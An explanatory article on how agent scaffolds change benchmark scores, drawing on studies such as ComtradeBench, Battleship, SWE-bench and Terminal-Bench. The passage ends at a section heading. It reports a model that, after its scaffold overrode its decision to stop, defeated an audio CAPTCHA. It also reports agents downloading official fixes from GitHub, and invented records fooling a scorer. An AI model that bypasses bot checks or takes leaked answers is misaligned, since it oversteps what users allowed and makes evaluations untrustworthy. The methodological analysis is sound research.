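Suppose a test is meant to measure whether a model can work out (3+4)×5−9 modulo 11. That task includes choosing the order of operations, which the program did in the parser run. The tester can either let the model choose the order or relabel the score as the performance of the whole system.

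The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a decision also has to vary and affect the score. In one version of ComtradeBench, the only decision left to the models was whether to retry or skip a page after a fault. They never skipped in 120 attempts, so the test couldn't compare their judgement, and more attempts of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

### Repairing ComtradeBench

A script with no language model scored 96.8 points on the published version of ComtradeBench, while Claude and Kimi scored 97.5. The scores were close because the scaffold handled the retries, paging and clean-up for every model. The scorer checked only the form of the submission and the agent's own report of its work. Zhang and colleagues submitted invented records in the right format, which scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the true records. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648.

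They made two repairs. They handed the scaffold's decisions to the model, and they compared each submission with the true records using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of submitted records that are correct, and recall is the share of true records that the agent submitted. An agent that submits two-thirds of the true records and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80.

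With both repairs, the average scores of eight models on five tasks ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B. To see whether one repair would have been enough, Zhang and colleagues tried all four combinations on a task with duplicate records. These are the results for five of the seven models they tested:

| Model | Scaffold decides, original scorer | Scaffold decides, F1 | Model decides, original scorer | Model decides, F1 |
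|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

When the scaffold decides, all the models tie under either scorer because the scaffold submits the same correct records for each of them, so a better scorer couldn't separate them. When the models decide, their scores differ, but the original scorer distorts the differences. It gives Llama 0.523 for submissions with no correct records and GPT-5 only 0.768 for perfect ones.

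The repaired test also showed why a model failed. In a follow-up, GPT-4o solved the duplicates task in 14 of 30 runs. It always began by requesting page 0, although the service numbers its pages from 1. In the successful runs it then requested page 1, and in the other 16 it kept requesting page 0. The original scaffold had hidden this weakness by handling the pagination itself.

A score of zero is harder to interpret when giving the model all the decisions also gives it a long copying job. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records when the scaffold handled the paging and wrote the final file, but submitted an empty file when it had to write out every record itself. On another task, with 750 records, output length limits would have kept even a perfect model to an F1 of 0.46 or less, so Zhang and colleagues left that task out of the ranking.

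They also examined τ-bench, in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. Its scorer compares the final state of a database with the correct one, and it rejected answers that had the right form but the wrong content. However, τ-bench comes with four scaffolds, and the choice among them affected the scores. Each figure below is the share of the same 15 retail tasks that the agent completed:

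| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| react | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o tied for first place with the "act" scaffold and came last with "react", but its scores differed by at most 0.267, which is only four tasks. When Zhang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet with the tool-calling scaffold and no change to the system, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. These results are a good reason to report which scaffold produced a score, but they cover too few tasks to measure how much the scaffold matters.

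### Battleship, one layer at a time

ComtradeBench's original scaffold left the model almost nothing to decide. In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) built a scaffold in layers to find out how much each part contributes. Their agent plays a version of Battleship in which the player can fire at a square or ask a question about the hidden ships. The board has 64 squares, 14 of which contain ships. The player has 40 shots and 15 questions, and each observation has a 10% chance of being wrong.

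1. **Belief tracking.** The program keeps 500 possible ship layouts that fit the evidence and fires at the square most likely to contain a ship.
2. **Planning.** The program also considers questions, and picks the shot or question that should narrow down the layouts most.
3. **Reflection.** The program tracks how accurate its predictions have been and switches strategy by preset rules when its confidence stays low.
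4. **Model revision.** When confidence stays low, a small language model may write the change of strategy.

Jung and Son also had several language models play without any of these layers. Each system played 54 games:

| System | Turns that used a model | Games won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | 0% | 27 | 50.0% |
| + planning | 0% | 40 | 74.1% |
| + reflection, switched off | 0% | 31 | 57.4% |
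| + reflection, switched on | 0% | 30 | 55.6% |
| + model revision | 4.3% | 29 | 53.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout alone | 100% | 0 | 0.0% |
| gpt-5-nano alone | 100% | 16 | 29.6% |
| gpt-5-mini alone | 100% | 42 | 77.8% |

Planning produced the only large gain, without using a model. Jung and Son say the 95% confidence intervals for the first two systems don't overlap, but the intervals they print, 37.1–62.9% and 61.1–83.9%, overlap slightly. The gain is probably real anyway. If the games were independent, the difference between 27 and 40 wins would be about 2.6 standard errors. But the 54 games used only 18 boards, three times each, so the gain is less certain than that figure suggests.

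The drop from 74.1% to 57.4% is odd because the reflection layer was switched off. Installing the layer also changed the rule for asking questions, and the agent asked 8.0 per game instead of 11.9. Jung and Son acknowledge this confound. It means they added the language model to a weaker scaffold than their best one, so we don't know what it would have added to the planner.

The model's effect is too small to measure with 54 games. The scaffold won one game fewer with the model than with preset rules. In an earlier set of 18 games, the model had seemed to help, with a win rate of 61.1% compared with 50.0%. It was a small model run on a local computer, and a stronger one might have made better use of its few turns.

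#### The objection that they built a solver

Jung and Son anticipate the complaint "you just built a good solver". They reply that a player can reach a win rate of around 75% either by adding planning code or by calling gpt-5-mini on every turn, and that they are asking where a model is still needed once the code is in place.

The objection is partly right. The second layer is a solver, and its 74.1% is evidence about the game and the programmers but not about any language model. That doesn't invalidate the experiment, which set out to measure the scaffold. But the conclusion that the model has only a small "residual" role depends on the order in which the parts were added. If the experiment had started with gpt-5-mini and then added the planner, the planner's role might have looked small and residual instead.

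Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, who created this version of Battleship, left more to the model. In their system the model suggests questions and translates them into code, and a program picks the most informative one. If p is the probability that the true answer is yes and ε is the chance of a wrong answer, the expected information from a question is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

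where H measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event in bits. With ε at 10%, a question that is equally likely to get either answer is worth 0.53 bits, and one with a 10% chance of a yes is worth 0.21. The program also chose the shots and decided when to ask. Llama 4 Scout's win rate against human players rose from 8% to 82%.

Scout's questions may have contributed a good deal to this. Jung and Son note that Grand and colleagues' system aimed more accurately than theirs, and suggest that questions written by a model are richer than those from their fixed list. But the two studies used different boards, so to measure what the questions add, someone would have to run Grand and colleagues' program on the same boards with questions from a fixed list.

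### Running the scaffold without a model

A no-model baseline is the same scaffold with the model removed or replaced by a simple rule. The script that scored 96.8 points on ComtradeBench and the Battleship planner are both examples. An even simpler baseline is an agent that does nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that such an agent passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, because those tasks require no change to the database.

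Baselines can also help explain a change in a score. In another ComtradeBench experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared two services with the same average reliability. One stayed at that level throughout, while the other became steadily less reliable and, partway through, cut the number of requests still allowed. The share of records that three models collected was 4.6 to 8.7 percentage points lower with the second service. A rule that always retried did 9.6 points worse, so most of the models' loss came from running out of requests rather than from worse decisions.

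A high baseline shows that a task, as set, doesn't need a model, though models may still be able to do it, as gpt-5-mini's Battleship score shows. A low baseline can result from a poor replacement rule, which makes the model's contribution look larger than it is. Testers should therefore try a few sensible rules before crediting the whole gap to the model.

### Removing one part

Testers can also switch off one part of a scaffold and keep everything else the same. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) recommends that such a test specify what support changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran this kind of test on a simple scaffold for medical tasks. One set of tasks required the agent to work through hospital and insurance websites in a browser. On these tasks, removing the summaries of earlier steps lowered Qwen3.6-35B's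 score from 0.44 to 0.05, usually because the history then exceeded the model's input limit. Removing the written plan did not change Qwen's score but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.18 to zero.

These results apply only under the test's conditions. Wang and colleagues set a low limit on input length so that the summaries would matter. The commercial and open-source scaffolds they studied allowed longer inputs and summarised in only 2–5% of runs.

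The effect of a part also depends on which other parts are present. If two checks catch the same errors, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both might lower the score sharply. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) avoided this problem by testing all 32 combinations of planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 22% with tools alone, 43% with tools, reasoning and reflection, and 24% with all five parts. Removing only the planning instructions from the full set raised the score to 42%.

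The same part of a scaffold can also help one model and harm another. On HotpotQA, a test of multi-hop questions, adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 from 0.284 to 0.212 and raised the 70-billion-parameter model's from 0.369 to 0.441. Liu confirmed the harm to the smaller model over ten runs but tested the larger one only once, on 100 questions.

### Swapping models and scaffolds

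In a full grid, every model runs in every scaffold. The smallest useful version has two of each, with the same tasks, scorer and stopping rules throughout, according to Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. If each pair runs several times, a tester can split every score into five terms:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + rerun noise.

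The model effect is the difference between a model's average score and the overall average, and the scaffold effect is the same difference for a scaffold. The interaction is how much better or worse a model-scaffold pair does than those two effects predict. The residual is the difference between a single run's score and its pair's average. Each component's share of the total variance is the sum of its squared differences over all runs, divided by the sum of the runs' squared differences from the overall average. In a complete grid, these shares add up to 100%.

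Wang and colleagues ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and rerun noise for 18%. On workflows with clinical data, where agents rarely succeeded, rerun noise accounted for 40%. Without repeated runs, this noise could not have been separated from the interaction between model and scaffold.

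Other studies divide the variance very differently:

| Data | Models | Scaffolds | Model's share | Scaffold's share | Share of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tasks | 5 | 5 | 58% | 12% | 12%, plus 18% noise |
| SWE-bench Verified, all public runs | 111 | 65 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping runs | 10 | 10 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 55 | 45 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
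| 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% |

The middle three rows come from Bulut's *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), which used public results from two benchmarks of programming and command-line work. Its shares refer to ability estimated from those results, not to raw scores. The last row follows from the grid of scores that Zhang, Xu and colleagues published. In these four rows, the pair's share includes rerun noise.

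The first SWE-bench row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. If a company runs its own model only in its own scaffold and scores 70%, the data can't show whether a good model made up for a mediocre scaffold or the reverse. Bulut's statistical method still produces a split for such runs, but the split comes mostly from the method's assumptions. The next row uses only models that ran in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that ran at least two models. That left 35 of the 166 runs, so the estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% for the scaffold's share.

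Even those runs can't show cause and effect, because teams chose which models and scaffolds to combine. But the estimates of the models' ability look sound. Bulut estimated each model's ability on Terminal-Bench without using its results in the benchmark's standard scaffold, and the estimates correlated at 0.95 with those results. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) reports a similar correlation of 0.974, but its estimates included the standard scaffold's results.

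The choice of systems can explain the contrast with the last row, but confounding can't, since every model in that grid ran in every scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, and three scaffolds that ranged from a bare loop to one with error recovery and checks at every step. Bulut's data, by contrast, include models from 2023 to 2026. A wide range of models raises the model's share, and the same holds for scaffolds. Wang and colleagues' results show this effect within one set of tasks, questions about long patient histories. The scaffold had a larger main effect than the model among their three main models, but a smaller one when they included the other two.

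Zhang, Xu and colleagues also found that, in six of nine comparisons, which of two models scored higher depended on the scaffold. Some of these reversals could easily be noise. In the simplest scaffold, GLM-5.1 led Kimi K2.6 by half a percentage point, or one solved task in 200 attempts.

The opposite conclusion, that the scaffold hardly matters, needs the same caution. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) attribute 41.4% of the explained variance to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold. They ran more than 25,000 trials in eight areas of science, but compared only two scaffolds, both simple loops that let the model choose its next action. Their claim that scaffold engineering alone can't repair the models' reasoning may be true, but a comparison of two similar scaffolds is weak evidence for it.

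### Equal budgets

A scaffold that calls the model 85 times has 85 chances to find a good idea, so comparing it with a single attempt doesn't show whether its design helps. An equal-budget test gives the simpler system the same amount of computation. For example, that system might take a majority vote among 85 separate attempts.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one model working alone with five designs in which several copies debate or share the work. With the same number of thinking tokens, the single agent did as well or better, unless its ability to use its context was impaired. One likely reason, described in *PACE* (2026), is that every extra call repeats instructions and earlier messages. Suppose the limit is 10,000 tokens and each call needs 500 tokens of instructions. A single agent that makes one call has 9,500 tokens left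 for thinking. Five agents that talk for three rounds make 15 calls, which leaves 2,500 tokens, or about 167 per call.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) also matched budgets but reached the opposite conclusion. It tuned each method's settings and found that the best multi-agent designs were more accurate for the same compute, with the largest gains on hard tasks. The disagreement may come from the tasks, the tuning or the definition of the budget. The definition matters because two systems that use the same number of thinking tokens can differ in total computation, time and cost.

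Matching budgets rules out extra computation as the explanation for a gain, but it doesn't show who made the decisions. The Battleship planner uses no tokens, so a token limit would not count any of the programmers' strategy.

### Supplied steps and unfamiliar tasks

A tester can check whether a model can divide a problem into steps by comparing how well it does using its own division and using one a person supplies. If it does much better with the supplied division, as GPT-5.2 did in mathematics when it received hints, it can carry out the steps but has trouble finding them. If it fails with both, either it has trouble carrying out the steps or the supplied division doesn't suit it.

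Supplied steps can also give away the answer. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful attempts, including the reasoning and tool results. One or two steps were enough to improve results in areas with a well-defined procedure, such as predicting material properties with machine learning. Agents working out a molecule's structure from its spectra improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. That improvement is poor evidence that they could have solved the problem with a bit of guidance, because they had little left to solve. A stricter test would supply the sub-questions but not the answers.

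Another problem is that designers can build the solution to a known test into the scaffold. Testing on tasks they haven't seen addresses this. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) used one agent, in two nearly identical versions, for ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, mazes and command-line work. The agent could write its own tools during a run, but the developers supplied no special logic for any of the environments. A good result in an environment that the designers haven't seen can't depend on rules they wrote for it, though it can still depend on a well-designed general scaffold or on similar tasks in the model's training data. This team already knew ARC-AGI-3, however, because the agent was a simplified version of one they had built for it.

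### Dividing a 55-point rise

Suppose a tester runs two models in two scaffolds and gets these scores:

| | Thin scaffold | Thick scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 60 |
| Strong model | 70 | 75 |

The score rises by 55 points from the worst pair of model and scaffold to the best. The thick scaffold adds 40 points to the weak model's score and 5 to the strong one's. Switching from the weak model to the strong one adds 50 points in the thin scaffold and 15 in the thick one. If the gains of 40 and 50 points added up, the best pair would score 20 + 40 + 50 = 110. The actual score is 35 points lower because the strong model already does some of what the thick scaffold does.

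The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what a part adds over every order in which someone could add the parts. With two parts there are two orders:

scaffold = ½ × [(60 − 20) + (75 − 70)] = 22.5

model = ½ × [(70 − 20) + (75 − 60)] = 32.5.

These add up to 55, so the scaffold gets 41% of the rise. But no scaffold in the grid added 22.5 points. That figure comes from a rule that splits the overlap evenly, which is fair in that it favours neither part. The scores don't show which part supplied the work that either could have done.

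Other reasonable methods give other percentages. Splitting the variance of the same four scores, for example, attributes 27% to the scaffold, 57% to the model and 16% to their interaction. The choice of starting point changes the percentages even more. If the tester replaces the weak model with no model at all, and both scaffolds then score 0, the scaffold's Shapley value is ½ × (0 + 5) = 2.5 out of a rise of 75, or about 3%. If the thick scaffold instead scored 55 without a model, the scaffold's Shapley value would be ½ × (55 + 5) = 30, or 40% of the rise.

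Real systems have the same problem. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies Shapley values to the modules of language-model agents and reports that modules with high values predictably improve performance when combined. Liu's results are less encouraging. On HotpotQA, reflection had a slightly positive Shapley value, but adding it to tool use lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average F1 from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten runs.

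Liu reports that tool use accounts for 70% of the scaffold's value, counting the values of harmful parts as positive. If those values are counted as negative, the five parts' values add up to a total gain of 0.164. Tool use has a value of 0.177, or 108% of that gain.

When parts interact, a tester should publish the whole grid, because the useful number depends on the decision. In the invented example, someone who has the weak model and is considering building the thick scaffold needs the 40-point figure, while someone who already has the strong model needs the 5-point figure, and the average of 22.5 would mislead both.

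## How much the scaffold changes scores on current agent benchmarks

Several studies published in 2026 tested multiple models with each of several scaffolds, and their main findings seem to contradict each other. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the choice of scaffold often affects the score more than the choice among frontier models of similar strength. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) concludes that a harness buys "tokens, mostly".

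### Gaps of ten points or more

SWE-bench Pro tests whether agents can fix problems in real software projects. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in SWE-Agent, the standard scaffold Scale Labs uses, and 55.4% in Claude Code, though Quesma (2026) notes that the second score is self-reported. Morph (2026) gives intervals of about ±3 points for scores in Scale's set, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 9.5-point gap. But the two scores come from different teams, whose setups may have differed in other ways. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 51.4% for the same model, only 4 points below the Claude Code score, in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers little more than a command line.

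In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they compared SWE-Agent, which has special commands for editing code, with a general-purpose scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report the leaderboard's largest gaps between scaffolds: GPT-5 scored 46% with SWE-Agent and 12% with the general-purpose scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% and 34%, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points.

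*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 274 office and programming tasks in seven scaffolds, running each combination once. The share of tasks that GLM-5.3 fully completed was 13.5 percentage points higher in OpenCode than in Codex. With credit for partly finished tasks, OpenCode's lead shrinks to 1.7 points.

Some small models have ranges almost as wide. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three open-weight models once in each of six scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in AutoCodeRover, and the other two models had ranges of 28 and 37 points. Zhao and colleagues ran AutoCodeRover and another scaffold, Agentless, without some of their usual testing steps, which may have widened the ranges. Without these two scaffolds, GLM-4.7-Flash's range shrinks to 9 points, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's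 is still 41.

### Gaps of a few points

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested models on 80 private programming tasks, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Each model attempted every task twice in its vendor's scaffold and twice in a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in its vendor's scaffold than in the neutral one, with a 95% interval from −10.0 to +7.5. GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in its vendor's scaffold, with an interval from −4.4 to +6.9. For both models, the vendor's scaffold could therefore have raised or lowered the score by several points.

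The average for Opus also combines two opposite results. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on the 61 tasks from software projects and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 from programming contests. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data, so it still needs to be tested on new tasks.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds, trying each of 50 Terminal-Bench Pro tasks once per combination. Scores differed between scaffolds by at most 2 points for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 8 points for MiniMax M2.5, and the 95% interval for the 8-point gap ran from 0 to 18. But one scaffold, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose.

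That ratio looks too high. Goose's total for Qwen comes to roughly 750 tokens per turn, although an agent normally resends its instructions and history every turn. In Liu and Han's experiments, the fixed instructions of even the plainest scaffold took about 800 tokens per step. Vats and Golev used the total that Goose reports, and they acknowledge that differences in counting may contribute to the gap.

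Liu and Han ran the most careful of these comparisons. They tested seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that gives the model only a command line. They also reran every model with nothing changed, though some of them not in all three scaffolds. The main tests were the 45 hardest usable tasks from SWE-bench Verified and, for four of the models, 445 others.

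On the hard tasks, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same setup also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. The equal rates don't by themselves prove that the scaffolds are equally good, because they don't show the direction of the changes. If six of 45 tasks change, the score moves by 13 points when all six change in the same direction, but stays the same when three improve and three get worse.

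Liu and Han therefore checked whether each scaffold reliably did better on particular tasks. With the two Qwen models, they looked at tasks on which two scaffolds produced different results in both runs. The same scaffold did better both times on 5 of these tasks, and the better scaffold changed on 7, about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models in the same way, the same model did better both times on 10 of 15 tasks.

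The larger set gave tighter limits, with the 90% interval excluding a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Researchers at Berkeley also found differences of only a few points in a smaller study, according to Dickson (2026) in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*. They ran seven models in three scaffolds on 60 tasks, three times each.

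### Ranges, averages and rerun noise

The findings conflict partly because they rest on different statistics. A range shows the gap between the two most extreme scaffolds, while opposite effects can cancel out in an average. In Yao and colleagues' data, one model's full-credit rate varies by 13.5 points, but averaged over all models and tasks, the mean scores of the five best scaffolds differ by just 1.0. Liu and Han found almost no difference on average, yet OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard one.

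Some of any range is noise. Suppose a share f of n tasks changes outcome between two identical runs, with gains and losses equally likely. The standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is then

√(f/n).

With Liu and Han's 13% for f, we can compare the published gaps with what reruns alone would produce:

| Study | Tasks | Gap for one model, in points | Standard deviation between reruns |
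|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, o4-mini | 50 | nearly 48 | 5.1 |
| Vats and Golev, MiniMax M2.5 | 50 | 8 | 5.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 100 | 44 | 3.6 |
| Yao and colleagues, GLM-5.3 | 274 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Liu and Han, Qwen3.8-27B | 445 | 9 | 1.7 |

The 13% rate comes from hard programming tasks and may not apply to every benchmark, so these figures are only a rough guide. Noise could easily explain the 8-point gap but none of the others. Comparing more scaffolds also widens the gap between the best and worst scores by chance. If Yao and colleagues had run seven identical scaffolds, we would expect the best and worst to differ by about 4 points.

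### When a scaffold gets in the way

The large gaps that remain often come from a scaffold that does badly with a particular model. In Harness-Bench, each model's best scaffold beat its median scaffold by 0.7 to 3.4 points in mean score, and its worst scored 2.6 to 35.8 points below the median. For all ten models, the worst scaffold was further from the median than the best was. The most extreme case was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 25.9 in Goose and 34.3 in Nanobot but at least 58 in each of the other five scaffolds.

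Scaffolds can change scores for mundane reasons. When a response from Qwen3.8-27B exceeded the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. In Liu and Han's larger set, 34 OpenCode attempts ended this way, and all but one failed. Liu and Han also cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a gap that reflects how the scaffold was connected more than how it was designed.

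Tight resource limits also make the scaffold matter more. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context. Changing the scaffold to shorten old tool results and respond to stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that a scaffold with full checks scored 8.5 to 13 points higher than a bare loop, but they allowed only 50 steps per task, which may have contributed to the gap. In Liu and Han's study, bare scaffolds did about as well as elaborate ones, and one model averaged 141 steps on hard tasks with the bare scaffold.

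Good scaffolds can make a large difference too. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 combinations of model and scaffold on each of three benchmarks, counting one run per task. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5's best scaffold scored 16 points above its middle one, and its worst scored 11 points below.

### Weak models and strong ones

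Jain (2026), in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, ran a controlled trial in which agents built a small web service. An attempt counted as a success only if the service passed all 178 acceptance tests. Some agents worked from a written brief alone, while others also received interface specifications, examples and tools that tested their code as they worked. These are the results for ten attempts each:

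| Model | Brief only | With the extra scaffold | Cost per attempt, brief only → scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | not given → $0.273 |
| GPT-6 Sol, a frontier model | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.406 → $2.679 |

Luna's improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but Jain tested only one application. The trial also doesn't separate the effect of the testing tools from that of the additional specifications. Sol didn't need the scaffold for this job because it already succeeded every time without it, but it might benefit from the scaffold on a harder job.

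Larger comparisons give this pattern weaker support. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher mean scores varied less across scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, the blogger micjm (2026) used data from the company Ramp on 13 models, each run in its own scaffold and in a generic one. GPT-6 Luna lost 9.8 points in the generic scaffold, Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. General ability explained about 30% of the variation in these changes (p = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8, although their general ability was almost equal.

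The scaffold's effect also depends on how hard the test is for the model. On Terminal-Bench 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 3% and 10% depending on the scaffold, a range of only about 6 points. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, ranged from 30% to 57%. A scaffold can add little when the model fails almost everything or already solves almost everything. The claim that weak models gain more therefore holds best for tasks that a weak model can nearly do and a strong one can do easily.

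*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) examined scaffolds that another agent edited automatically in response to failures. The edits fixed recurring problems such as short timeouts and fragile setup, but a consistent set of hard tasks remained unsolved.

### Scaffolds that suit a model

Developers can train a model for a particular scaffold or adjust the scaffold to the model. According to *DCAS* (2026), almost every open model that is good at command-line work learned mainly from records of OpenHands. Liu and Han cite the same paper's evidence that models trained on one scaffold's records can lose as much as 29 points when they move to another. Devstral-Small's results fit this account. Its developers worked with the makers of OpenHands, and it solved 54 of Zhao and colleagues' 100 tasks in OpenHands, 44 in OpenCode and 22 in mini-SWE-agent.

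For frontier models, the vendor's own scaffold has no consistent advantage. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on the third. Codex was not the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra on any of the three. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

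In Li and colleagues' most striking result, Claude led GPT on Terminal-Bench 4 by 7.9 points in OpenHands but trailed it by 30.2 points in PI, a minimal scaffold. Claude's lead amounts to five tasks out of 63 and could be noise. GPT's lead in PI and the 38-point swing between the scaffolds are much harder to explain as noise. The scaffold therefore changes how the two models compare, even if Claude isn't really better in OpenHands.

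#### Who starts a repair

To find out why, Li and colleagues studied ten pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task in OpenHands and PI. They recorded each failure that the agent could act on and how the agent responded. They also noted whether the model began the response itself, the model acted after a message from the scaffold, or the scaffold performed the response. The model began 180 of the 192 responses itself.

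The 94% figure counts only failures that produced a usable signal, and the scaffolds differed a good deal in which failures did, so it doesn't measure the model's share of the credit. PI sets no time limit on commands, so in 34 runs a command never finished and the model received no signal that anything was wrong. OpenHands stopped 55 runs after the model repeated the same failing action. In 48 of these, Kimi K3 had kept leaving out a required part of an edit command.

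One image-editing task shows how the scaffold and the model each contribute. Kimi wrote a script that left the image editor waiting for input. In the PI scaffold, the command hung until the 40-minute deadline. In the openJiuwen scaffold, the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out the cause, found that the image was already finished, and checked it.

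These habits help explain why different scaffolds suit different models. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI and did well there, while Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks. Kimi's poor results in PI were also partly due to connection errors with the model's provider, which cut off 25 of its 62 runs on Terminal-Bench 4. Li and colleagues counted these runs as failures.

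A scaffold's prompt can also change the outcome without adding any knowledge. In one task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out, and asked the user to complete it. Two scaffolds ended the run there with a score of zero. A third, OpenJiuwen, twice sent a standard message to continue, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, passed the audio version of the test and finished the task. The model had this ability in all three scaffolds but used it only after OpenJiuwen overrode its decision to stop. Many users would prefer the runs that scored zero, because in those the model left the CAPTCHA to the user.

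### What to ask of a published score

1. *Which scaffold produced it, in which version and with what limits?* *Harness Engineering* (2026) notes that OpenAI delivers Codex's model-specific prompts from its servers, so the scaffold can change without a new release of the program. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" to accompany every score. It would describe the running environment and budgets, tools, handling of context, rules for retrying and stopping, logs, checks and permissions.

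2. *What stayed the same in the comparison?* To compare models, a tester can use one scaffold for all of them or run every model in several scaffolds. In November 2026, Morph listed a top score of 61.5% on SWE-bench Pro among models in Scale's standard scaffold and 89.9% among scores that vendors reported. The two figures belong to different models, so the gap of 28 points doesn't measure what a scaffold adds.

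3. *How many tasks and reruns are behind it?* In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant for that run alone. The difference was no longer significant when they combined the two runs. They recommend publishing a rerun with every claimed difference between scaffolds.

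4. *Could the agent find the answers?* Liu and Han discarded their early runs with internet access because the agents had downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of DeepSeek and Qwen attempts. Kapoor and colleagues had to exclude a customer-service scaffold because of leaked test data.

5. *What counted as success, and what did it cost?* In Harness-Bench, agents reached 80% of the available credit in about half of the general tasks but full credit in only about a quarter. Vats and Golev recommend reporting tokens per solved task alongside the pass rate. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% in PI at $4.66 per task and 52.4% in DeepSeek's scaffold at $19.94, so the more expensive setup was also the less successful one.

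## Whose ability a score shows: the ARC-AGI-3 dispute

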